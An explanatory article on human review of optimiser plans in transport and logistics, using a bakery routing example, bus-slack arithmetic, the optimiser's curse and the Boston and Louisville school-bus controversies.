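# Human review of optimiser outputs in logistics and transport

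## What does a transport optimiser decide, and what is human review of its plans?

Transport and logistics firms use software to decide which van visits which customer, which train goes first through a junction and which driver works which shift. This kind of software, called an optimiser, searches for the plan with the best score among those that satisfy stated conditions. In human review, a person inspects the plan and has the power to accept, change or reject it.

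The mathematics goes back to 1959, when George Dantzig and John Ramser posed the Truck Dispatching Problem. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, describes the original problem, in which identical petrol trucks leave a central depot, deliver each service station's full order in a single visit, and return to the depot. Researchers now call this the capacitated vehicle routing problem, because each vehicle has a limited capacity.

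A plan is the optimiser's whole output, such as a timetable, a roster or a set of routes. A recommendation is a single action, such as a reroute or a change in train order, that the optimiser proposes to the person running the service.

### Two vans and four cafés

*Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction* (Liu, Marriott and colleagues, 2018) describes an optimisation model as a set of constraints, which determine whether a solution is valid, and an objective, which measures how good a solution is. The optimiser searches over decision variables, which are the choices left open. For example, suppose a bakery has two vans, each with room for ten crates, and four cafés to supply. The table gives driving times in minutes and the morning's orders.

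| | Café A | Café B | Café C | Café D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the depot | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| From A | – | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| From B | 4 | – | 11 | 11 |
| From C | 8 | 11 | – | 6 |
| Crates ordered | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The decision variables are yes-or-no questions. In the standard formulation that Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers*, set out, x(i,j,k) equals 1 if vehicle k drives straight from place i to place j, and 0 if it does not; y(i,k) equals 1 if vehicle k serves place i. Even this tiny bakery has fifty such variables. With c(i,j) as the cost of driving from i to j, the objective is to

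minimise Σ c(i,j) · x(i,j,k), summed over every i, j and k.

The first constraint is that the y values for each café must add up to 1, so that exactly one van calls. The crates ordered by each van's cafés must total no more than ten. Both vans must leave the depot, and a van that arrives somewhere must also leave. Another constraint forbids a closed loop of cafés with no link to the depot. A dispatcher would not think to state this rule, but without it a program could return such a loop as a valid route.

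If both vans go out, there are seven ways to split the four cafés between them, but five exceed the vans' capacity. One of those five, with A and B in one van and C and D in the other, would take only 67 minutes, but A and B together need eleven crates. The two remaining plans are A with C and B with D, which takes 76 minutes, and A with D and B with C, which takes 81. The optimiser returns the 76-minute plan.

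### What "optimal" covers

That plan is optimal only in the sense that no other plan that obeys the written constraints has a lower total. This does not cover anything outside the model, so the plan can be optimal even if driving in the morning rush takes longer than the times in the model, or if café D is closed when the van arrives.

The best plan also sends one van out full. If A or C orders an extra crate, the plan no longer works, whereas the 81-minute plan has room for one more crate in each van. Spare time or capacity like this is called slack. A plan is brittle if it scores well under the assumed conditions but fails badly when they change slightly. Optimisers tend to produce brittle plans when the objective does not reward slack.

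On large problems, the optimiser's plan may not be optimal even within its own model. There are about 550 billion ways to divide forty cafés between two vans, before considering the order of the stops. Vehicle routing is NP-hard, and no known method solves every large case to proven optimality in a reasonable time. *Neural Networks for Local Search and Crossover in Vehicle Routing* (2022) put the practical limit for proven optimality at 200 or 300 customers in most test cases, with running times that were hard to predict. Approximate methods could find good routes for 1,000 customers in minutes.

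Researchers have made slow progress since then. *The XL Instances and the CVRPLib Best Known Solution Challenge* (Queiroga, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that they have proved the optimum for 61 of 100 standard test cases with 100 to 1,000 customers. The other 39 have only a "best known" solution, which most specialists believe is optimal or very close to it. The challenge's organisers then published 100 larger cases, with 1,000 to 10,000 customers, and invited teams to beat their starting solutions. In 30 days the teams submitted 1,932 improvements and beat the starting solution for 99 of the 100 cases, but the largest overall gain on any case was 0.419%.

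A firm that runs an off-the-shelf package for ten minutes will not get that close. In the same project's tests on the 100 older cases, ten-minute runs of Google's OR-Tools averaged 3.95% above the best known cost. Still, a few per cent of extra driving is a small problem compared with a van arriving at a locked door.

Reviewers are also better placed to catch a problem such as a locked door than to judge whether a plan is the best available. As Liu and colleagues point out, someone who knows the work can easily tell which of two plans is better on a clear objective, but can hardly tell whether a still better one exists among the billions of alternatives.

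### What firms optimise, and with what

Crew rosters have the same parts as delivery routes. The variables assign duties to drivers or cabin crew, the constraints include maximum hours and minimum rest, and the objective is usually cost. On railways, the optimiser often decides which train goes first after a delay. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, cite the Rail Control System of the Swiss Federal Railways, which gives controllers live monitoring and routing options. They also describe air traffic flow management, where planners spread flights and assign controllers to keep workloads balanced. Some of that planning happens up to seven days before the flights, so people have ample time to examine a recommendation. The remaining cases are job assignments, in which the optimiser matches a ride request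 to a taxi, a container to a terminal truck, or an inspection flight to a drone.

The software behind these uses may be an exact solver or a heuristic. An exact solver runs until it has proved that no better plan exists. It does not have to list every plan, because it can show that whole groups of plans cannot beat the best one found so far. A heuristic is faster but does not provide this proof. The simplest heuristic, nearest neighbour, repeatedly sends the van to the closest unserved customer. Stronger heuristics take a complete plan and keep improving it by changing where customers appear in the routes.

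A learned model replaces the hand-written rule with one that a neural network has learned from example problems. Results so far are uneven. Ba and colleagues ran such models, without retraining, on 110 public delivery benchmarks. On average, nearest neighbour's solutions were 20.39% above the best known cost, and those of a strong conventional heuristic were 0.85% above it. One learned model, ReLD, averaged 4.58% above it on the 107 cases it could finish. Another, SIL in its quick mode, finished only 76 and averaged 36.16%. *JAMPR+/L2D* (2026) reports that its own learned model beat classical heuristics in the first seconds of a run. However, the developers were testing their own model, and Ba and colleagues had already warned that earlier claims of this sort often relied on comparisons with weak or handicapped rivals.

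The dispatch agents on sale in 2026 put a language model, the technology behind chatbots, between the dispatcher and the rest of the software. Much of their work is clerical. In FreightWaves' *AI moving from back office to driver's seat in trucking operations*, the vendor Datatruck describes a product that reads freight documents, answers brokers' questions about where a truck is and helps search for loads. Its co-founder does not think AI is ready to negotiate loads. Another vendor, project44, has announced agents meant to resolve scheduling problems themselves. All of these descriptions come from the companies selling the products.

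Research prototypes take a larger part in the allocation itself. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026), a survey on drones, describes language models that turn an operator's request into input for a solver, then compare and explain the resulting assignments. *PortAgent* (2025) uses a language model to adapt vehicle-dispatching software to new container terminals. Technician-level users achieved an average success rate of 86.67%, and the paper attributes the system's limits to ambiguous requests and random variation in the model's output. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (2026) lists a system that wrote programs producing valid routes for 46.80% of a set of hard problems, compared with 15.20% for a rival method. The review still counts optimality and running time as limitations.

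An agent of this type can make a mistake before the search begins. If the language model turns "D opens at nine" into the wrong constraint, the solver will return the best answer to the wrong problem, even if it works perfectly.

### Review, challenge and override

The operator is the dispatcher, controller, planner or captain responsible for running the service. Suppose the bakery's dispatcher opens the plan at six, half an hour before loading starts. She compares it with the order book, finds nothing wrong and accepts it. She has completed a review, even though she changed nothing.

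On another morning, the dispatcher notices that a van will reach café D at about half past seven, long before it opens. She asks the planner who maintains the model to correct the opening time or explain why the visit can stay as planned. This is a challenge, which is a reasoned objection that someone must answer but that may not change the plan. An override replaces all or part of the plan with a person's own choice. For example, when café A rings to add a crate, the dispatcher drops the 76-minute plan, pairs A with D and B with C, and sends the vans out on those routes.

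She can do this easily only until the commit point, the moment after which changing a plan is much harder or impossible. At ten past six the swap takes a few clicks, but by a quarter to seven the crates have been loaded into the wrong vans.

What happens if she does nothing depends on the type of review. Under review by consent, nobody loads a van until she approves the plan, while under review by exception, loading starts at half past six unless she stops it. If she is stuck in traffic that morning, the bread is delayed under review by consent, and a plan that nobody has read goes out under review by exception.

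A dispatcher at her desk may also fail to catch a bad plan, and psychologists distinguish two ways this happens. Complacency is when people monitor an automated system too little because they expect it to work. For example, the dispatcher is on the phone to a supplier and never opens the plan. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking it against other evidence. In this case, the dispatcher opens the plan and has D's opening hours on the wall beside her, but approves the early visit because the software proposed it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias also leads people to overlook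 problems that the system fails to flag. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) quotes the clause of the EU's AI Act that names automation bias and requires providers to enable human overseers to stay aware of it.

### Operators and the people a plan affects

The van driver who gets the longer round and the café owner who waits for the bread have none of these powers. They are affected people, meaning that the plan shapes their day but they do not run the service. A driver can complain to the dispatcher, go through a union or refuse an unlawful shift. A passenger can usually only complain, often after the bus has failed to come. Such an objection counts as a challenge only if someone has a duty to answer it. Affected people may also have information that the model lacks, since it is the driver who has stood outside café D at half past seven.

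Operator and affected worker are roles, and one person can hold both. An airline captain who receives a proposed reroute is an operator and can decline it. The same captain is an affected worker when next month's roster arrives, because it is somebody else's plan.

One reason for review is that people on the ground learn of closed roads, sick colleagues and extra crates before anyone enters them in a model. Another is accountability. In air traffic management, as Leyli-abadi and colleagues note, human operators bear the ultimate responsibility for safety, and it is hard to hold people responsible for plans they had no chance to refuse. But review causes delay and costs wages. A controller who reorders trains after a breakdown may have very little time. Datatruck's co-founder told FreightWaves that a dispatcher who used to handle five trucks now manages 15, a saving that shrinks if the dispatcher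 has to check every decision. Reviewers also make mistakes. When Liu and colleagues showed people a routing program's intermediate solutions as it ran, seeing them raised people's trust in a solver whose plans were 30% worse than a good solver's.

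## Why can a plan that is optimal on paper fail in service?

The bakery's 76-minute plan is optimal within its model but can still fail on the road for any of five reasons: the model omits a constraint, its data are wrong or out of date, it treats a forecast as certain, its objective poorly represents what the service needs, or the optimiser has removed slack that looked like waste. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder argue in *Weasel*, a study of military planning software, that every tool of this kind will sometimes give brittle answers because its model simplifies the world and leaves out factors that affect the outcome.

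### Where the model and the road differ

Dispatchers know many rules that nobody has entered in the software. For example, a tall lorry cannot use the road under the railway bridge, and two trainees should not share a shift. If a rule is missing, the optimiser will break it whenever that lowers the total. Removing a constraint can never make the best score worse, because every plan that was valid before is still valid. If the bakery's planner had forgotten the limit of ten crates, the optimiser would send one van to A and the other to B, D and C. Anyone comparing the plans by score alone would choose this one, because it takes 64 minutes instead of 76, but it puts twelve crates in a van with room for ten.

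Wrong data can also reverse the ranking of two plans. If roadworks have added six minutes to the road between A and C since someone last updated the table, the 76-minute plan really takes 82 minutes. The 81-minute plan, which avoids that road, is now better. The table also gives the same time in both directions for each pair of places. That is often wrong where there are one-way streets, and *SPACE* (2026), a paper on learned routing solvers, notes that times in urban express delivery often differ markedly by direction.

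A forecast can be right on average and still lead to a bad plan. Suppose a lorry has an hour to reach a ferry. The motorway takes 40 minutes on four days out of five and 90 minutes on the fifth, an average of 50, while the coast road always takes 55. A model that contains only the averages selects the motorway, so the lorry misses the ferry one day in five, when the coast road would have got it there on time every day. A flight-planning tool from the 1990s had a similar weakness because it treated weather forecasts as fact. Hayes and colleagues describe some of its routes as fuel-optimal but needlessly risky by human standards.

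Even with perfect data, the objective may measure the wrong thing. Suppose a railway's optimiser minimises total delay, counted in minutes per train. At a junction, it must hold either a commuter train with 600 passengers for four minutes or a train with 20 passengers for five. It holds the commuter train, which delays passengers by a total of 2,400 minutes instead of 100.

### Slack that looks like waste

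Slack in a timetable is time when a bus stands still while its driver is being paid. An objective that counts only vehicles or paid hours gives slack no value, so the optimiser removes it. A bus might make three runs in a row, each with an independent 0.2 probability of overrunning by ten minutes.

With no slack, the third run starts on time only if both earlier runs kept to time, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so it starts late 36% of the time. With five minutes of slack after each run, the third run starts late only when the second overruns, which happens 20% of the time. If only the first run overruns, the bus starts the second run five minutes late, and the next break absorbs the rest of the delay. With ten minutes after each run, every break absorbs a whole overrun and the third run never starts late.

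How much this slack costs the operator depends on the timetable. Suppose each run is a 50-minute loop and the operator has promised a bus every ten minutes.

| Slack after each run | Third run starts late | Average delay at the start of the third run | Buses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 4 minutes | 5 |
| 5 minutes | 20% | 1.2 minutes | 6 |
| 10 minutes | Never | 0 minutes | 6 |

With five minutes of slack, each bus comes round every 55 minutes. Five buses could then leave only every eleven minutes, so the operator needs a sixth to keep the ten-minute interval. With six buses, each cycle can last 60 minutes, which leaves room for the full ten minutes of slack without adding another bus. The operator must therefore choose between five buses that often start late and six that keep to time.

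A sixth bus and driver are expensive, and a firm might reasonably decide to accept the delays. However, an optimiser that only minimises vehicles returns a five-bus plan without anyone having made that decision. Tight bus routes went badly wrong for Louisville's school district in 2023.

The example also makes the timetable look better than it is by assuming that overruns are independent. If one traffic jam delays both earlier runs, the no-slack bus starts its third run late only 20% of the time, but each time it is 20 minutes late.

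### The optimiser's curse

The plan an optimiser chooses can perform worse than expected even when the estimates behind it are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who take estimates at face value and choose the option with the best one should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, because this favours options whose cost estimates are too low.

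Suppose a firm compares ten plans that would each truly cost 100. Its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. Each estimate is as likely to be above 100 as below it, so the chance that all ten are above 100 is one in 1,024. The lowest estimate is therefore almost certainly too low. On average, the lowest of ten such estimates is 1.54 standard deviations below the true value:

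100 − 1.54 × 5 ≈ 92.3.

The firm budgets for 92.3 and pays 100. With thirty plans the winning estimate would average about 89.8, and with a thousand about 83.8.

An optimiser may consider far more than a thousand plans, but the errors in their cost estimates are not independent. Most of the plans share many roads, and an error on a shared road shifts all of their estimates together without affecting which plan is chosen. The optimiser's curse is also weaker when the plans' true costs differ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an average disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations for three equal options, 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for the middle case because of an error in the simulation. Good routing plans often have very similar costs, which puts them nearer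 the 0.85 end of this range.

Smith and Winkler recommend correcting for the curse with Bayesian methods, which adjust each estimate according to its reliability. If the true costs of plans vary around 100 as widely as the errors do, the adjustment moves each estimate halfway to 100, so 92.3 becomes about 96.2. When all the estimates are equally reliable, this changes the budget but not the choice of plan. It can change the choice when some driving times come from years of records and others are guesses, because the lowest unadjusted estimate will then often be based on a guess.

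The same bias can inflate claims about how much an optimiser saves. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model from data, used it to optimise a decision and reported an improvement. All but two used a model to calculate the improvement, and 35 used exactly the same model that had chosen the decision. They then simulated a programme for placing refugees in cities, in which no assignment could do better than a random one. The usual model-based evaluation still showed employment gains of about 60%.

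Placing refugees is a different problem from routing vans, but a vendor who calculates a fleet's savings from the optimiser's own driving times runs the same risk. A fairer test would choose at random which days use the old plan and which use the new one, then compare the hours that drivers actually worked.

### Learned solvers on unfamiliar inputs

A learned solver can also produce a poor plan because the day's orders do not resemble its training examples. In *MixRoute*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested POMO, a standard learned solver trained on examples with 100 customers scattered evenly over a square. On new examples of the same kind, its delivery plans cost 0.93% less than those of LKH3, a strong conventional heuristic. POMO's plans cost 8.30% more than LKH3's when the customers lay in stripes, and 8.34% more when the vehicles' capacity changed.

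Vehicle capacity matters because the network receives each order as a fraction of a full vehicle. An order of five crates is 0.25 of a van that holds 20, but 0.02 of a lorry that holds 250. Replacing the vans with lorries changes every fraction, even if the customers and their orders stay the same. On a public set of benchmark cases, POMO's plans averaged 11.80% above the best known cost. Yi and colleagues' modified version reduced this to 7.94%, but it did worse than POMO when the width of delivery windows changed.

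*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, 2026) examines how the neural solver POMO builds a route for a single vehicle. POMO works clockwise around the map, moving back and forth between outer and inner customers. This works well when customers are evenly scattered, but when they are in separate clusters, the vehicle makes unnecessary trips between clusters. The researchers retrained POMO on clustered examples, and its results improved on every layout they tested. The weakness therefore comes at least partly from the training examples.

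Other changes can do more damage. *SPACE* reports that on one type of delivery problem, the gap between the general-purpose solver URS and its reference solutions rose from 5.07% to 17.47% when distances differed by direction of travel. In *SEAFormer* (2026), the learned solver POMO was 47.3% above the best known cost on 60 cases with 1,000 customers and delivery windows. Both results come from developers introducing a competing solver. SEAFormer's best version had a gap of 7.4% on the same cases, so not all learned solvers fail this badly.

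These plans usually still obey the constraints. *SPACE* explains that solvers of this kind block any next stop that the van has already visited or that would break a rule such as the capacity limit. The driver gets a round that is valid but much longer than necessary, and the dispatcher may see nothing wrong with it.

### Optimisation models written by language models

*AlphaOPT* (2025) found that language models writing optimisation models made more mistakes in the mathematics than in the code. For example, they often turned "at least" or "at most" into "exactly", which rules out good plans.

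Training can make these mistakes harder to notice. *PEARL* (2026) describes a language model trained with feedback from a solver. Before training, 66.2% of the model's failures involved code that did not run properly. Afterwards the figure was 14.3%, and the remaining failures were mostly programs that ran but stated the wrong problem. A dispatcher will notice a crash but gets no such warning when a program runs normally and returns a bad plan.

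*FrontierOR* (2026) tested twelve language models on writing programs for 180 planning problems from published research. Programs by the best performer, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, ran on 99% of the problems in a small trial but produced a valid plan within the time limit for only 69% of the large cases. The remaining 31% includes time-outs, so it does not measure modelling errors alone. Typical errors across the twelve models included missing capacity constraints, which can result in a plan that puts more crates in a van than it can hold.

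On the 50 hardest problems, the starting programs gave valid plans in 65% of the test cases. Three methods raised this to between 89% and 96% by using feedback to revise the programs over up to 20 rounds. During revision, a separate checker tested each plan against rules that experts had verified. A firm whose rules are known only to its dispatchers would have to write them down before it could build such a checker.

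Someone who cannot read an optimisation model's code may have no way to catch an error in it. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) describes an agent that changed an optimisation model at a decision-maker's request and left one school out of an assignment constraint. The decision-maker could not detect the mistake and agreed to proceed.

A wrong model can also give the right answer for a while. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) points out that a model may return the expected value by accident even though it allows the wrong set of plans. If the bakery's model has no crate limit, it will still return a good plan on mornings when orders are small, so a quiet week would not reveal that the limit was missing.

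### What an operator can spot

Operators are most likely to catch a fault when it affects one place and they already know the missing fact. A dispatcher who has heard about the roadworks between A and C can correct the plan. A controller can see that a packed train is waiting for an empty one, and a planner looking at a map may notice a van driving back and forth between two towns. Operators still have to look at the right part of the plan, which is harder with forty routes than with two.

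Small errors spread across a plan are much harder to see. If the model allows one minute too little at each of 60 stops, every line of the plan looks reasonable, but the driver finishes an hour late. The driver will soon know that the round is too long, and comparing the planned times with the van's GPS records would show where the extra hour was spent.

Probabilities are hard to judge by eye. An experienced bus controller may know that the third run is often late, but is unlikely to work out that five minutes of slack would cut late starts from 36% to 20%. It is harder still to trace how one late bus affects every driver and connection that depends on it. A computer can estimate both by simulating the timetable thousands of times with random delays, which is a form of stress test.

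Computation is also the only practical way to find out that a learned solver's routes are 12% too long. Running a conventional solver on the same orders gives the dispatcher a second plan, and people can readily judge which of two plans is better, as Liu and colleagues noted.

To detect the optimiser's curse, a firm needs months of records showing whether its chosen plans regularly cost more than their estimates. A single round that costs 100 against an estimate of 92 may have run over by chance.

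An operator can see from a loading list that a van will carry twelve crates, but cannot see that the model is missing a limit when today's orders stay below it. To find the omission, someone has to run the model with orders large enough to exceed the limit.

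## What happened when Boston and Louisville optimised their school buses?

School districts in Boston and Louisville used optimisers to redraw bus routes and reset school start times, and both met fierce objections. Boston's parents saw the new start times nine months before they were due to take effect, and the district withdrew the changes within weeks. In Louisville, the people who ran the buses received the final routes about three weeks before school opened. The district went ahead, and on the first morning most buses arrived after the bell.

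Districts optimise start times and routes together because one bus can serve several schools if they open at different hours. A bus that unloads at a 7:30 school can collect a second group of children for an 8:30 school. Spreading out start times saves buses and drivers, but some children then have to start very early or finish very late.

### Boston's new start times

Boston Public Schools launched a national competition in the winter of 2016 to find a better way of constructing bus routes (Bertsimas, Delarue and colleagues, 2020). Dimitris Bertsimas of MIT and his doctoral students Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin won. Their program took about thirty minutes to do a job that used to take several weeks, according to law professor Ellen Goodman's essay *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* in The Regulatory Review (2019). The team also produced a schedule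 of start times meant to let teenagers sleep later, cut costs and distribute the convenient hours more equally between racial groups.

The Boston School Committee approved the change unanimously on 6 December 2017, according to Boston Magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won't Change Start Times in 2018*. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that the new schedule changed the hours of 84% of the city's 125 schools. The Associated Press (2017) reported that more than 94% of students in grades 7 to 12 would start at 8 am or later, up from 27%.

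The schedule was hardest on younger children. Some parents learned that their child's school would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30, and families with children at different schools faced up to three bus schedules. GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017) records the objection that earlier dismissal also meant paying for more after-school care. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and about 80 testified against the schedule. "Your algorithm does not value our kids," one mother told the committee, according to a press report collected by the parents' group QUEST.

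The superintendent, Tommy Chang, defended the schedule as fairer. In GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017), he points out that only 10% of white students started before 8 am, compared with 31% of black students and 27% of Latino students. Under the new schedule, just under half of the elementary students in each group would start that early. The groups would be equal, but early starts would be more common in all of them, including those the change was meant to help.

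The same schedule looked better for every major racial group on a measure that counted students of all ages. The Regulatory Review reports that about 54% of each group would start between 8 and 9 am. Under the old schedule, white students had the largest share in that slot, at 39%. Both sets of figures can be correct, because teenagers gained while many younger children lost. The school committee had to decide which age group should count for more, because the optimiser could not.

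The MIT researchers noticed that most critics at the meeting came from wealthier parts of the city. Bertsimas later told K-12 Dive, an education news site, that "when your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture." Joichi Ito, another MIT professor, thought people would have considered the new schedule better on the whole if they had understood its aims. However, Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times* reports that the Boston NAACP and other groups warned that the changes would disproportionately harm families of colour. They argued that poorer households have less flexibility to rearrange work and childcare, which is a reason to reject the schedule even if one understands its aims.

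The district had consulted widely beforehand, reaching about 10,000 students, relatives and staff through 17 community meetings and other outreach. But, as Goodman explains in The Regulatory Review, the consultation had not made clear how the changes would affect students' schedules. A parent at a meeting could support later start times for teenagers and learn only in December that this meant a 7:15 start for a six-year-old.

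Families also had no way to contest the result for a single school, so parents who wanted a different hour had to oppose the whole schedule. WBUR's *BPS Reschedules Start Times, Parents Push Back* (2017) lists the help the district offered, including after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to another school. The district did not offer to go back to the computer and adjust one school's hours. A parent quoted in the report called the schedule "a fait accompli".

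They won on 22 December, sixteen days after the vote. Chang wrote that the changes had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended", according to GBH. The district kept the optimised bus routes, which removed almost 50 routes and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year. By abandoning the new start times, it gave up as much as $15 million in further savings. In a statement reported in WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*, Chang said the existing hours still contained "institutional inequities".

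Goodman suggests that the researchers could have run the program again with more weight on keeping existing hours, especially for families with children at several schools. The resulting schedule would have been less equal, but it might have won enough support to survive.

### Louisville's routes

Dozens of policymakers sent requests to the MIT team because of the publicity from Boston, and Bertsimas's company, Dynamic Ideas, developed new software for school transport, according to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*. Dynamic Ideas also trades as AlphaRoute, and used that name when it worked for Jefferson County Public Schools, Louisville's district.

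The fullest account of that work is Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program*, an audit the district commissioned after the failed first day of school in August 2023. The auditors did 101 interviews, visited 32 schools and surveyed principals, 109 of whom responded. They found that the district had hired AlphaRoute in 2021 without competitive bids, and saw no sign that anyone had checked its references. AlphaRoute disputes several of the audit's findings about its routes.

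The district badly needed to use fewer drivers. It had run 770 routes in 2021–22, but by August 2023 it had fewer than 600 drivers, down from more than 900 a few years earlier, according to Louisville Public Media's *JCPS officials working to fix bus fiasco as students return to school*. It was also introducing a school choice system that let families in West Louisville choose a school near home, while existing students could stay where they were under the old boundaries. Staff estimated that serving both arrangements at once would alone require about 100 more routes.

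The main events of 2023 were as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 March | The school board approves new start times |
| 8 May | AlphaRoute delivers a first set of routes |
| 13 June | The district sends AlphaRoute new student data |
| 10 July | AlphaRoute delivers a second set of routes |
| About 17 July | AlphaRoute delivers the final routes |
| 24 July | The district publishes the stops and routes |
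| 9 August | School opens |

The board therefore approved the start times before anyone could check them against a full set of routes. In a normal year, the district finished and reviewed its routes by 1 July and used July for late changes. In 2023, staff had one week between receiving the final routes and publishing them, and another 16 days before the buses ran.

### Who planned the routes, and what they could see

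Three people led the work for the district: the director of its mapping department, the chief operations officer and a retired chief of staff who had returned as a consultant. The transport director asked to join them months before August, but the district refused. The former operations chief told the auditors that he was not allowed to invite the transport director to planning meetings with the superintendent. Some staff explained that the transport director was fairly new and had other problems. Others said that the transport department's route specialists lacked experience or would not be objective.

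As Prismatic Services points out, the department had more than 100 years of combined experience running school buses. The planners also left out the food service and IT departments, and several principals said their requests for updates had been rebuffed.

The three planners did not have enough information to judge the routes themselves. In January 2023, AlphaRoute emailed them a solution that used about 570 buses, with a list of start times and charts of how many buses would be on the road during the day. The email said that students would walk farther and ride longer, but did not say how many students or by how much. According to the audit, the district did not receive:

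- the number of buses that each school would need;
- the number of students who would walk farther, and whether the distances were acceptable;
- the number of students who would have longer rides, and whether the times were acceptable;
- confirmation that the routes followed the district's other rules, such as the time allowed for loading young children;
- the total working time for each bus once its runs were joined together, which would have shown how long each driver's day would be.

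The July delivery was no easier to check. AlphaRoute supplied the raw data and access to its software, but no summary that managers could use to assess the routes as a whole. The district had also sent AlphaRoute changes affecting the stops of about 17,000 students. It never received written confirmation that AlphaRoute had made the changes, and did not do a full check itself.

One of the planners' own documents contained a clearer warning. AlphaRoute had asked the district how many seconds to allow for each stop and for each child getting on or off. The district's representative, apparently unsure, wrote "60?" and "10?". AlphaRoute changed these to 30 and 5 in its notes.

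The difference is large over a morning. Suppose a run has 15 stops and 45 children. With the district's guesses, loading takes 15 × 60 + 45 × 10 = 1,350 seconds, or 22.5 minutes. With AlphaRoute's figures, it takes half as long. If the district's guesses were right, a driver on AlphaRoute's schedule would finish the first run about 11 minutes late and the third about 34 minutes late, even without traffic.

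According to the spreadsheet, some district staff believed they had told AlphaRoute that buses could arrive up to 40 minutes before the morning bell or after dismissal, but only in unusual cases. AlphaRoute treated the 40 minutes as generally acceptable. It also assigned some buses to several schools that finished at the same time, so children at all but one of those schools had to wait.

### Errors and warnings

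The transport department's coordinators first examined the routes closely in mid-July and quickly found serious faults. According to Prismatic Services, AlphaRoute had overlooked two schools, Byck Elementary and W.E.B. DuBois. About 1,500 students who had stayed at their old schools had no stops. The routes also lacked stops at daycare centres and stops for special education students from five schools. Some children would have had to cross a multilane road without a crosswalk to reach their bus.

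Coordinators could correct these faults, but had trouble seeing the effect of each correction. Most buses now followed different routes in the morning and afternoon, and separate depots often controlled the two routes. A coordinator who added a morning stop could not easily find out which depot needed to add the matching afternoon stop. Staff estimated the extra driving time one stop at a time with Google Maps or Waze, and worked for 35 days without a day off.

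Some principals also raised concerns about the routes. In the audit's survey, 77% of principals said they had "many concerns" when they first saw their schools' routes. Of the 101 who said they had told someone, 56% had gone to an assistant superintendent or their immediate supervisor. The auditors ran this survey between December and early January, after months of late buses, so some principals may have remembered their early doubts as stronger than they were.

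The drivers' warnings are better established, because the superintendent, Marty Pollio, confirmed them within days. "Our bus drivers told us that the routes were too far and too hard," he said, according to Louisville Public Media, adding that the district should have listened. Several days before school opened, district leaders also had a written list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late.

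On 9 August, 68% of the school arrivals recorded by GPS came after the morning bell. The late share rose from 45% at schools that started at 7:40 to 82% at those that started at 9:40, as one would expect when each bus has little slack between runs. In the afternoon, 16% of arrivals came more than 45 minutes after dismissal. Some of the late arrivals may be false readings, because the district had not set up the GPS boundaries around schools correctly.

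On the first day, the last children got home shortly before 10 pm. The district cancelled classes for the next week, and high school students stayed at home longer than younger ones. In December, 66% of the principals surveyed said transport was much worse than the previous year.

### The dispute over blame

AlphaRoute and Pollio at first blamed the 5,000 stops that district staff had added in July. AlphaRoute said staff had not updated travel times on some routes or adjusted the buses' later trips. John Stovall, president of the drivers' union, also thought the lack of time for added stops was the biggest problem.

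Prismatic Services replied that staff had to add many of the stops because AlphaRoute had left them out. Prismatic's estimates of the stops needed to repair the plan add up to 5,018, almost exactly the number that staff added. However, 3,000 of these come from assuming that each of the 1,500 missing students needed their own stop in the morning and another in the afternoon, although neighbours often share a stop. Neither AlphaRoute nor the district could explain exactly why staff had added the stops.

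AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, told Louisville Public Media that the claim about two missing schools was "100% untrue". He said fewer than 100 students lacked a morning or afternoon stop. He said the routes delivered in May were meant to be final, but the district asked for a new version and did not send the data until mid-June. Emails obtained by the broadcaster confirm that the district sent student data on 13 June for a "Final Scenario", but they do not show whether the May routes would have worked.

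The two explanations for the extra stops are compatible. AlphaRoute may have left out stops that the district had to restore, and restoring them in a hurry may have made the buses later. Some of this was predictable from AlphaRoute's own account. One of its representatives told the auditors that the July routes were only meant to be "about 80% complete", so people would have needed time to finish them.

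Hanlon also accused the auditors of a conflict of interest, because Prismatic Services advises school districts on start times and routing. Its founder, Tatia Prieto, replied that the firm sells neither algorithms nor routing software, and that it had disclosed its earlier work for Anne Arundel County in Maryland. That work matters because the audit uses the county to argue that Louisville could manage with fewer buses. Anne Arundel had slightly more eligible students but needed only 519 buses, compared with 554 for Louisville's morning service. District staff objected that much of the Maryland county is water.

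The district's management accepted 16 of the audit's 17 recommendations, according to Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit*. Management objected mainly to what Prieto had told the board in person. Rob Fulk, the new operations chief, called her claim that the district was only 17 drivers short "patently false". He also believed that staff had already trimmed the routes about as far as they could.

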